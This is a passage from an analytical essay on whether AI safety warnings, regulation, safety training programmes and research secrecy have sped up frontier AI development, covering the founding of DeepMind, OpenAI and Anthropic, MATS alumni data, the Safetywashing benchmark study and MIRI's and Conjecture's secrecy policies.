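Deadlines can also make developers hurry. The EU gave AI systems that were on sale before 2 August 2026 four extra months to add hidden marks to the text and images they generate, while systems released later must have them from the start. A developer could therefore gain a little by launching in July. Adding the marks costs little, so few companies would rearrange their plans to get the extra time.

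Export controls gave chip buyers a much stronger reason to rush. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared Washington would tighten its rules, as it did two months later. For a time, the threat of controls probably gave Chinese developers more compute than they would otherwise have had. American companies would have a similar reason to finish a large training run before a pause took effect, only if they thought the pause was likely to become law.

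There is therefore fairly good evidence that deadlines cause a rush, though the best example concerns chip purchases by companies behind the frontier. Evidence that political opposition has sped up frontier development is weak and very hard to collect, since a government that favours speed would have done much of the same without that opposition.

### Concentration and secrecy

Some critics think safety policy will leave too few people in control of AI. In September 2026, Matthew Petti argued in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, that would-be regulators, including the heads of AI companies, are pushing the technology towards an unaccountable monopoly. A ban on uncontrolled research, he wrote, would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of tools to defend against its misuse. He pointed out that even in the hopeful scenario in *AI 2027*, by well-known safety researchers, the US government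 brings all the AI companies together under the president's control.

Some evidence suggests that regulation can favour established companies. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that the GDPR led websites to use fewer outside technology suppliers, and that concentration among those suppliers rose by 17 percent. Stern found that small companies were less likely to be the first to market a new kind of medical device, which fits with the higher cost of going first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but objects to letting Amodei's company set the pace for everyone, because it is winning the race. An antitrust waiver that let competitors agree on speed might also help them keep out newcomers.

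Concentration could speed up AI development or slow it down. If four equal companies pooled their compute, Gan's exponent implies that the combined project could move twice as fast as any one of them. It could also choose to move more slowly, because it would have no domestic rival to fear. Its pace would depend on what its owners, or the president, wanted.

The effect on openness is easier to predict. A rule that made open-weight models too risky to publish would send some customers back to frontier companies, as a ban on Chinese open-weight models would. Researchers outside those companies would lose models they can study and improve, which would slow the spread of ideas.

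Petti's argument applies much more to bans than to transparency duties. The EU's AI Act makes developers publish information they might prefer to keep secret, and it reserves its heaviest duties for the most advanced models, which small companies seldom build. By contrast, a ban that allowed only a few approved companies to continue might well slow AI, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether those companies were following the rules.

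## Risk warnings, recruitment and the founding of AI companies

The backlash of September 2026 came from people who rejected warnings about AI. Some people who believed such warnings founded or funded the companies that now lead the field, and so may have sped up AI development much more than the backlash did.

Anyone who warns that AI could wipe out humanity is also claiming that AI could become extremely capable, which would make it worth a fortune. Some listeners accept that AI will be powerful but doubt that it will be dangerous, so they want to invest. Others accept that it will be both but think somebody will build it whatever they do. They may decide to build it themselves because they think they would be careful.

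Whether founding a new, careful AI company lowers the risk of disaster depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that powerful AI carries a 20 percent risk of disaster if an existing company builds it first, and a 10 percent risk if the new company does. If the new company has a 30 percent chance of being first, founding it lowers the overall risk from 20 to 17 percent. But one more competitor may make everyone hurry. If that adds four percentage points to every company's risk, the overall risk rises to 21 percent.

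### Altman's remark and DeepMind's first money

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI). Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for two decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, since he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this, but his claims about DeepMind and OpenAI concern particular events.

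The evidence is strongest for DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel and secured his backing at an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel paid for. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became a major funder of AI safety work, invested in two later rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

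The founders didn't need Yudkowsky to give them the idea. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, and in 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century. Yudkowsky mainly helped them find money, which was scarce. Fortune (2025) recounts that Altman told Bloomberg some people were afraid to talk to him even in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI effort. DeepMind probably had a harder time four years earlier, so the introduction to Thiel may have saved it months or even years.

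The effect on AI as a whole was probably smaller. AlexNet, which convinced many researchers of the power of neural networks, was developed in a Toronto university laboratory in 2012, independently of Thiel's conference. Its success would have drawn money into the field anyway. Early warnings about AI probably sped up the founding of companies that aimed at general intelligence more than they sped up the development of the methods those companies used.

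Thiel is also an example of a funder who is interested in AI but doesn't share the worry about its risks. Gizmodo partly credits him for Yudkowsky's career, but reports that in a 2025 talk Thiel described the Antichrist as someone like Yudkowsky who wants to stop all science.

### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that drew on Yudkowsky's work. In May he emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI in December.

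Musk had long warned about AI, and he wanted OpenAI to be a non-profit that would counterbalance Google. He competed with Hassabis for Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, and persuaded him to leave Google and become OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2023). Altman later called Musk a "talent magnet and attention magnet" (Fortune, 2023). Testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, Altman called him a "critical contributor" and said that people had doubted OpenAI could raise enough money after Musk left its board in 2018 (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

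OpenAI has said its non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The second figure includes $30 million that Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI, pledged in 2017. Musk and Open Philanthropy, both worried about AI, therefore supplied roughly half of the donations. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, far more than all the donations combined, but by then OpenAI had a staff and a record that Microsoft could judge.

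Fear of AI in Google's hands was clearly one of the reasons for founding OpenAI. Yudkowsky's role is harder to establish. Bostrom's book is a plausible link between Yudkowsky's ideas and Altman's, but the claim that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start the company rests mostly on Altman's word.

### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others by 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes his later work at OpenAI. By 2017 he and Paul Christiano were the company's whole safety team, and he worried publicly about an arms race between AI developers. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that OpenAI might form a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls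 that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

Amodei also helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the people at OpenAI who were most worried about AI were also helping to advance it. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues.

The first large investments came from people who shared their concern. Tallinn led a $124 million round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and supporter of effective altruism who was later convicted of fraud, led a $580 million round in 2022. Google and Amazon invested afterwards. Before ChatGPT, a company with no product would probably have found it much harder to raise $700 million from ordinary investors.

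In 2026 Hassabis complained that AI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and said he feared a race to the bottom, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Two of his main competitors were founded partly because people worried about how earlier companies would handle AI.

Some people in AI safety therefore think that their movement's past efforts to spread concern and recruit researchers may have done more harm than good. Others reply that anyone who blames the movement for these companies must also credit it with the field of safety research, without which the world would face the same dangers with less understanding of them. This may be a good defence of the movement, but it doesn't change how much the movement sped up AI development.

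People also disagree about whether new warnings have the same effect as earlier ones. When few people took AGI seriously, those who worried about it made up a large share of those willing to work on it. Thousands of researchers and investors now take it seriously, so convincing one more person should matter much less. One participant in the debate countered that people who think independently about where AI is heading still contribute an unusual amount, because more conventional researchers follow the path they lay out. That might be true of a few exceptional thinkers, but hardly of most people who hear a warning today.

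### Where safety trainees go

Training programmes deliberately recruit people into AI safety, and some of them go on to make AI more capable. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, has published the most data. It had 446 alumni by January 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

In 2024 MATS surveyed people who had attended its first four programmes, and 72 replied. Of these, 49 percent had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping an AI system safe even if it's misaligned), and 29 percent did alignment research independently. Only one person, or 1.4 percent, worked on capabilities. Two more people who worked on capabilities replied too late to be included in the statistics.

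The true share could be much higher, because 54 percent of alumni did not reply. If one in five of those who did not reply had gone into capabilities, the share for all alumni would be about 11 percent. Someone at MATS later gave a similar figure of eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. Both figures depend on how people describe their work. Members of safety teams at frontier companies generally counted themselves as working on alignment, even though some safety techniques make products better. A 2025 MATS survey with 123 replies doesn't show how many alumni work on capabilities, because its categories for safety organisations and frontier companies overlap.

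Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, has defended this leakage by arguing that safety research is much more neglected than capabilities research. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), he estimated that one additional safety researcher offsets the risk from 5–10 additional capabilities researchers. The person who gave the eight-to-one figure thought one might offset nearer 100. On either estimate, MATS would reduce risk even if half its alumni went into capabilities.

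But these are estimates of risk, and a safety researcher doesn't cancel a capabilities researcher's effect on pace. One defender of such programmes imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, with MATS adding 500 of each. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1, but the number of capabilities researchers also grows by 5 percent. If progress grew with the square root of their number, it would be about 2.5 percent faster, which would shorten the 18 months in Gan's scenario by almost two weeks.

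The real effect of MATS is probably much smaller. If one in nine of its 446 alumni worked on capabilities, about 50 people would. Adding them to the hypothetical 10,000 would save about a day and a half over 18 months, and less if some of them would have taken such jobs anyway. In the 2025 survey, alumni most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills and strengthening their résumés, which would help them get jobs in either safety or capabilities.

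Counting people could also mislead, because a few researchers may matter far more than the rest. Altman said in 2025 that companies were betting on a "medium-sized handful" of people to find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that one offer elsewhere in the industry reportedly exceeded $1 billion. If a safety programme inspired one such person to enter AI, and that person later moved to capabilities work, they could have a larger effect than all the programme's other alumni.

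A programme might reduce this danger by choosing people who care about the risk. Simon Lermen, who attended MATS twice, wrote in 2025 that some participants in his second cohort seemed never to have thought much about AI causing extinction, though most were very concerned. In the discussion that followed, one side argued that people without this concern would take the best-paid job. The other replied that curiosity or pride in good work can also lead someone to build useful safety tools. But building more powerful AI satisfies curiosity and pride at least as well, so neither motive does much to keep people from moving to capabilities work. MATS could be more selective, since about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer of 2026.

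Safety programmes also train people who may slow AI down. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. Other alumni planned to work on AI policy in government.

### People who leave AI companies

Nobody seems to have published a full count of where former safety staff have gone, but Alexander says dozens have left AI companies to warn about AI or campaign against it. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a non-profit. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this might have cost him $2 million in shares. He then founded the AI Futures Project. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the backlash of September 2026, probably gave up millions of dollars.

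Others left to join or start a competitor. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's long-term safety team with Leike, founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence. The departure of Amodei and his colleagues, who left over safety and created another frontier developer, probably had the largest effect on the pace of AI.

A company with a good reputation for safety may attract researchers who want to work on it. In 2023 OpenAI promised its long-term safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, but the team reportedly received only a small part of that before its leaders left. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped create ChatGPT, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment. Anthropic gained a leading expert on reinforcement learning, though he left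 after about six months to join another start-up.

Anthropic also appears to have an advantage in retaining staff, though not necessarily because of safety. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of recently hired staff for at least two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. But DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff without the same reputation for safety, and people may also stay at a fast-growing company because they expect their shares to rise.

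When a researcher moves from one frontier company to another, the frontier may not advance any faster. A safety team speeds up AI more if it helps a company hire people who would otherwise refuse to work on AGI at all. One writer suspects that Altman hired prominent safety researchers partly to stop people from seeing AGI companies the way many see tobacco companies. There is no direct evidence of this motive, but a scientist with doubts about AGI will presumably find it easier to join a company that employs respected critics of the technology.

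### Did Anthropic shorten timelines?

In 2023 a critic of Anthropic guessed online that the company's existence over the previous nine months had shortened AI timelines by 3–5 months. The critic argued that OpenAI then had almost no rivals at its level, so without Anthropic it could have waited longer to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 and would have been under less pressure to add features. In the critic's view, each new feature pushed other companies to respond.

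Some evidence supports the first step. In *The Atlantic* in November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, and that its leaders decided to release ChatGPT quickly. But OpenAI was also watching other rivals, including Stability AI, which made a popular image generator. Willison quotes an October 2022 email in which Altman told the board that he wanted to release a small language model "before Stability or someone else does", partly to make it harder for new efforts to get money. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have made much the same decision out of fear of another company.

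Holden Karnofsky disagreed with the critic's next step. He is a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he had a personal interest in the question. He objected that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. He argued that companies would have continued their research without the early release, and that those already at the frontier had plenty of money. In his view, GPT-4 would have been just as impressive without ChatGPT before it, and policymakers would have started paying attention later.

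The critic answered that the total acceleration could be larger than the delay avoided, because earlier investment and earlier AI tools would speed up everything that followed. Karnofsky thought nearly all the events that draw in money and talent would have happened eventually, so moving them forward by three months should not move the end point forward by more than three months.

The available estimates support Karnofsky. Even Habryka, who thought ChatGPT had greatly accelerated AI, put the effect of its release at 8–16 weeks, and Christiano put it at 1–4 weeks. The critic's estimate of 3–5 months is about 13–22 weeks, but Anthropic can have caused at most part of the release's effect. In the earlier calculation, GPT-4 would have started the same boom 15 weeks later, so the boom would have to make progress more than seven times as fast to bring later milestones forward by 13 weeks. The critic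 also thought Anthropic had hastened GPT-4, which would add to the effect, but there is less evidence for that. An effect of a few days to a few weeks seems more likely for that period.

Anthropic's defenders point out that it held back its own chatbot. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, but didn't release it until March 2023, after OpenAI's models had narrowed the gap between Claude and what the public could use. Releasing it in summer 2022 might have started the AI boom months earlier, though a chatbot from a little-known company might also have attracted little notice. Waiting was a real sacrifice, but it could only prevent a speed-up that Anthropic itself would have caused, so it doesn't offset any pressure that the company's existence put on OpenAI.

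The other defence is that a careful company at the frontier can change how its rivals and governments behave. In September 2023, Anthropic published rules that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. METR's predecessor had also promoted the idea, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. Such rules have slowed frontier development very little so far, but they may have made it safer, which is what Karnofsky mainly hoped for.

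The critic expected a company that needs investors and staff to oppose any law that would slow it down much. Karnofsky thought this was far from obvious, since large companies sometimes support rules that slow their whole industry. Amodei's 2026 call for limits on the pace of progress supports Karnofsky's view, although Amodei did not call for a pause. Altman and Musk supported the call, and an outside critic could hardly have won their support.

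Estimates from 2023 are of little use for judging Anthropic's effect since then. It is now one of the largest buyers of computing power, and its success with coding agents has given competitors a strong reason to build their own. If it didn't exist, however, many of its researchers and chips would be at OpenAI or Google. Concentrating them in fewer companies might even speed up frontier development, as with the pooled companies in the earlier example. Anthropic's net effect depends mainly on how much of the money it has raised would otherwise have gone into AI at all, and nobody has a good estimate of that amount.

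### Whether warnings are sales talk

After Amodei's call to slow down, some commentators said that AI companies were using talk of danger for profit. Alexander describes three versions of the charge. Companies might be advertising, by implying that an AI able to kill everyone could also do office work. They might be distracting the public from present harms such as plagiarism. Or they might want rules that only a few large, well-connected companies could satisfy.

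He considers all three clearly false, for three reasons. First, experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Second, the leaders who now give warnings held the same views before they had companies, as Amodei's 2013 debate shows. Third, such a plot would be very foolish.

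The survey shows that others share the fear the companies describe. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Alexander cites as an outside expert, is weaker evidence than Alexander suggests, because he worked at Google for ten years before resigning in 2023 to warn about AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so a founder evidently doesn't need to predict disaster to raise money.

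The claim that the plot would be foolish is also plausible, because warnings give lawmakers a reason to restrict a company, as in Sanders's proposed ban, and may drive away staff who take them seriously. Executives who sincerely believe a warning could still choose the timing and wording that suit their business. Alexander's evidence about their early views shows that they were sincere in 2013 or 2015, but it can't show that commercial interests don't influence what they say now.

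Even if warnings about AI are completely sincere, we can't infer from that how they affect the pace of AI. Musk and Altman warned about AI before founding OpenAI, and Amodei did so before founding Anthropic. If they had been pretending, concern about risk would have had little to do with why the companies exist. Alexander's case that they were sincere therefore also supports the view that such concern helped to create two of the leading AI developers.

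The advertising effect can also be unintended. Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 companies and organisations that maintain important software was a reasonable precaution, but it also showed every large software company that Anthropic's models could find flaws that others missed. No one has measured how much business this brought in. Investors who can already see the company's revenue probably learn less from its warnings than Thiel and Tallinn learned from Yudkowsky's, when they had almost no other evidence.

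## Attempts to do AI work without speeding development

Many people who worry about AI fear that their own research could speed up its development, and they have mainly tried two precautions. Some choose problems whose solutions would not make models more capable. Others keep their results from people who might use them to build better models, much as Anthropic held back its first chatbot for a time.

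### The safety–capabilities balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) explains how to choose such problems. It starts from the point that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more capable model makes fewer accidental mistakes but can do more damage if someone uses it maliciously. So if a model has also become more capable, a better score on a safety test doesn't show that the overall danger has fallen.

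Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two methods each raise a model's score for spotting unusual inputs from 70 to 80 percent, but one leaves its accuracy on ordinary tasks at 75 percent while the other raises it to 85. Hendrycks and Mazeika would count only the first as a clear gain for safety, because the second may simply produce a better model. They advise researchers who want to be especially careful to look for methods that leave general ability roughly unchanged.

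They argue that training a model on its users' preferences does badly by this standard because users prefer smarter models. They wrote this months before ChatGPT came out, so their approach would have flagged RLHF in time. They also reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced systems, because many neglected safety problems can be studied without doing so and other people will advance capabilities anyway.

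Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers to attach to their papers. Researchers explain how their work improves safety more than general capabilities, and name one way it could hasten general capabilities or catastrophic risks. They also tick a box if the work improves things like reasoning, planning, efficiency or helpfulness.

The published answers show how hard it is to find work with no spillover at all:

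- The makers of Jiminy Cricket, a set of text games for testing whether AI agents behave morally, had modified a popular software library so that it generated text faster. They acknowledged that this helped capabilities research, but left the box unticked because other tools gave similar speed-ups.
- Neural Cleanse is a method for finding trojans, which are harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a network. The sheet for it warns that reliable detection could make armed forces trust AI more.
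- Zou and colleagues, in *Representation Engineering* (2023), described ways to read and change concepts such as honesty inside a model. They conceded that if people worried less about deceptive AI, developers might be more inclined to race.

The last two answers concern what people do once AI seems safer, which researchers can't learn by measuring the model. Researchers who fill in the form are judging their own work, and they aren't asked how large any of these effects might be.

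### Which safety tests track general ability

Two years later Hendrycks helped to develop a check that doesn't depend on researchers' opinions of their own work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the title word for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Rescale each test so that all have the same average and spread.
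2. Find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, which statisticians call the first principal component. A model's capabilities score is C = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂, where each b is its rescaled result on one test and each w is that test's weight.
3. Give the same models a safety test, scored so that a higher number always means safer.
4. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by safety score, and calculate the correlation between the rankings. If the order is the same, the correlation is 100 percent. If it is reversed, the correlation is −100 percent.

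The capabilities score captured about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models, so one number describes their general ability fairly well. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. A safety test that correlates that strongly with them is hard to distinguish from another ability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 percent as low.

| What the safety test measures | Name of the test | Correlation with capabilities |
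|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 89% |
| Recognising what is morally acceptable | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating social groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get past safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
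| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Around half of the safety tests closely tracked general ability, including ETHICS, which Hendrycks had helped to create. Small choices in a test's design also mattered. Of two common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy and the other only 20.1 percent, because scores on the first also improve when a model is right more often. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell by argument alone whether a safety problem is separate from capabilities.

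A high correlation shows that more capable models do better on a safety test, but not that research on the problem makes models more capable. Someone might stop a particular model from repeating misconceptions without improving it in any other way. Ren and colleagues accept that comparing methods on one fixed model can isolate such gains, but they expect developers to abandon this practice once a test becomes popular, because using a bigger model is an easy way to raise the score.

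They advise safety researchers to leave aside problems that larger models will solve anyway and to work on those that will remain. This is good advice for safety, but it can increase the commercial effect of the research. If larger models don't become harder to trick, a company can't fix the problem just by spending more on training, so an outside researcher who solves it may be difficult to replace. Scores on tests of resistance to such tricks correlate only weakly with capabilities, but customers may still pay more for a model that is harder to trick, as with the image classifier that was harder to fool.

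Besides revenue, the method leaves out attention and rivalry. WMDP has a correlation of −88 percent because more capable models know more about weapons and hacking. Publishing such results may alarm a government into regulating AI or convince it that a rival's models are too powerful to ignore, and the correlation would be the same in either case. Ren and colleagues also excluded research on transparency because it had no well-established tests, so their results don't settle the argument about interpretability.

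### MIRI's closed research

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried keeping its research secret. Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought nobody could predict whether its theoretical work would help make AI more capable. The work might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower limit for each number so that users know how large an error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and Soares thought MIRI should spread ideas of this kind widely. The work might instead resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to discovering the methods that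 can. In that case, publishing it might speed up AI.

Soares also said that researchers had been avoiding whole lines of thought for fear of where they might lead, and that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. He therefore expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's own research, even though MIRI would find it harder to hire people, get criticism, work with outsiders and raise money. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the experiment would at least generate data about the consequences.

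In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the secret project he was most excited about had "largely failed". It had aimed to replace the foundations of machine learning with something easier to align. He didn't know whether the theory, the difficulty of the problem or MIRI's approach was to blame. MIRI received more than $6 million that year, so money was less of a problem than he had feared.

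The clearest account of how secrecy can hinder this research comes from *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*. Kwa, who joined MIRI in September 2022, says that Soares kept most of his detailed ideas even from the small team he was mentoring, because he thought the ideas were too close to capabilities insights. The team needed his approval to pass on anything he told them. Their own ideas grew out of his, so they would have had to work out which parts were his before sharing one, and this discouraged them from sharing anything. When they finally discussed the project with an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier.

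Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and difficulty communicating with Soares, so more openness might not have saved the project. He thought the ideas were probably not very dangerous, since the team had got stuck.

MIRI kept the policy for years. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an essay from October 2023, describes it as still in force. Soon afterwards, the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* put policy work and public communication ahead of research, leaving less work for the policy to cover. No one has shown that the secrecy kept a useful idea from an AI company. That would be hard to demonstrate, but MIRI's own leaders said the project had failed, so it probably had little to offer a competitor.

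### Conjecture's rules for hazardous information

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, wrote more detailed rules for information that could bring artificial general intelligence closer. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) lets staff discuss "secret" projects only with named individuals, "private" projects only with chosen groups, and "public" projects with anyone. Deliberately leaking protected information leads to dismissal.

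The company limited access even among its own staff because a leak becomes more likely as more people have access. If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. Even at 99 percent each, it is about 74 percent.

The rules had drawbacks, some of which Conjecture foresaw. Many employees relied on colleagues for most of their social life, and the company expected them to find it emotionally hard not to be able to talk about their work. One reader warned that if the manager who approved disclosures was busy, researchers might be months late in consulting colleagues who could help. Everyone on a secret project also had to agree before the company made it less secret, so projects known to more people were harder to disclose.

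Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, and another reader asked for a public report after six months. The company doesn't seem to have published one, so outsiders can't tell how long it followed the rules or whether they prevented anything.

### The 2023 debate about publishing interpretability

Interpretability researchers faced the same choice after H3 and Hyena drew on the study of induction heads. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, concern about H3 helped to start a debate in 2023 about whether the field should keep publishing. As a compromise, two safety researchers proposed that authors publish findings widely unless they might help capabilities, in which case authors would first show them to a few trusted people. They pointed out that nobody can take back a published idea, and warned that a few findings probably have most of the impact,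 so several harmless publications don't show that the next one will be safe.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, opposed secrecy. He thought researchers should consider whether a result would directly help someone build better models, but that trying to track every indirect effect would paralyse them. Soares wanted a large community whose members shared findings freely with each other but not with outsiders. The researcher Stephen Casper argued that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it.

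The field mostly kept publishing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out a research agenda that anyone could take up, and its contributors included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety groups. Some researchers want the spillover that others fear. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, urges the field to look for methods that lead clearly from analysing a model to improving it. One cautious group can't delay such methods much by withholding its own work when others are publishing them.

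Even in the best-documented case, secrecy would have done little to slow AI development. If Anthropic had withheld its work on induction heads, H3's designers would have lost one of their two diagnostic tests, but they might have found the same weakness with the other. No frontier model is known to use H3, so any delay at the frontier would probably have been negligible. Secrecy would also have deprived safety researchers of one of their field's most influential findings.

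*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that such caution is usually a mistake, because researchers who withhold work or avoid AI companies altogether slow AI only a little and lose influence over the people building it. One researcher replied that the choice depends on the idea. If everyone who builds advanced AI will have to discover something anyway, a safety researcher can wait until someone else publishes it and then discuss it freely.

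Suppose, as a simple case, that an idea would make frontier research 1 percent faster and that others would find it six months later. Keeping it secret for those six months would delay AI by a little under two days. That delay may be worthwhile if the idea has no urgent use in safety, but it hardly justifies working for years without criticism. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a rare idea that would speed up research by 20 or 30 percent, if its discoverer can recognise it in time.

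### Four candidates for near-neutral work

People who want to avoid speeding up AI development often suggest working on information security, defences against the misuse of AI, research on AI welfare, or pure theory. Each can still affect at least one of the inputs to development: money and compute, researchers, ideas, perceived rivalry, and permission to deploy.

Information security, which protects models and research secrets from theft, is the least neutral of these. Extra access checks slow a company's own staff. If they made a leading company's research 1 percent slower, Gan's 18-month scenario would last about five and a half days longer. But good security also attracts customers with sensitive data, and preventing rivals from copying a model protects the revenue that pays for the next one. If that revenue bought 1 percent more compute for research, it would offset about two of those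 days.

The effect on rivalry could be larger. A thief who stole a frontier model would catch up at once, and the original developer might then hurry to regain its lead. Strong security makes this less likely and could make a government more willing to let its companies slow down. It could also encourage investors to fund research that competitors can't steal. Security strict enough to get in researchers' way probably slows development on net, but security that doesn't hinder them could easily speed it up.

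Defences against misuse include repairing software before attackers can exploit it. This work produces no ideas for building models, but it can lead to their earlier release, because repairing flaws weakens the case for restrictions like the one Anthropic placed on Claude Mythos Preview. By the earlier estimate, releasing a major model three weeks sooner would bring frontier progress forward by about two days or less. Better defences may also prevent the kind of disaster that would lead to strict regulation.

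Researchers on AI welfare ask whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and what people would owe them if so. The field is small, uses little compute and attracts many philosophers, few of whom would otherwise build models. But answering its hardest question, whether AI systems have such experiences, may depend on interpretability research. Amodei notes that not understanding how models work makes it harder to judge whether they are sentient. Tools that helped researchers judge this could also help engineers develop AI.

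Concern for AI welfare has required little of developers so far. In 2025, for example, Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. A law against certain kinds of training could slow development greatly, but such a law is unlikely. Speculation that a chatbot might be conscious could also make it seem more advanced and attract users. AI welfare research is therefore close to neutral today, with a small chance of causing a large slowdown later.

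Pure theory probably comes closest to neutral of any work on AI itself. Soares observed that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Theory needs little compute, gives companies nothing to sell and rarely interests investors. It may slow AI development very slightly by employing mathematicians who could have joined an AI company, though it can also prepare newcomers for other technical work.

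The main danger is that a theory will turn out to resemble probability theory more than interval arithmetic. Soares thought this less likely to matter if powerful AI was near, because engineers would have little time to turn the theory into a method. By that reasoning, theory is closer to neutral now than it was in 2018, but it also has less time to improve safety. AI systems that can do advanced mathematics could weaken both conclusions by developing a neglected theory much faster than people would.

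Some defences against misuse are even closer to neutral because they don't involve AI. Better ventilation and stockpiles of masks would protect people from an engineered pandemic, whether or not someone had used AI to help design the virus. These measures require no machine learning researchers and give AI companies no ideas or revenue. However, a regulator might be more willing to allow the release of a model with more advanced biology capabilities if the public were better protected. No AI company is known to have based a release decision on a country's supply of masks, so this effect is probably tiny.

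## Estimating the size and direction of the net effect

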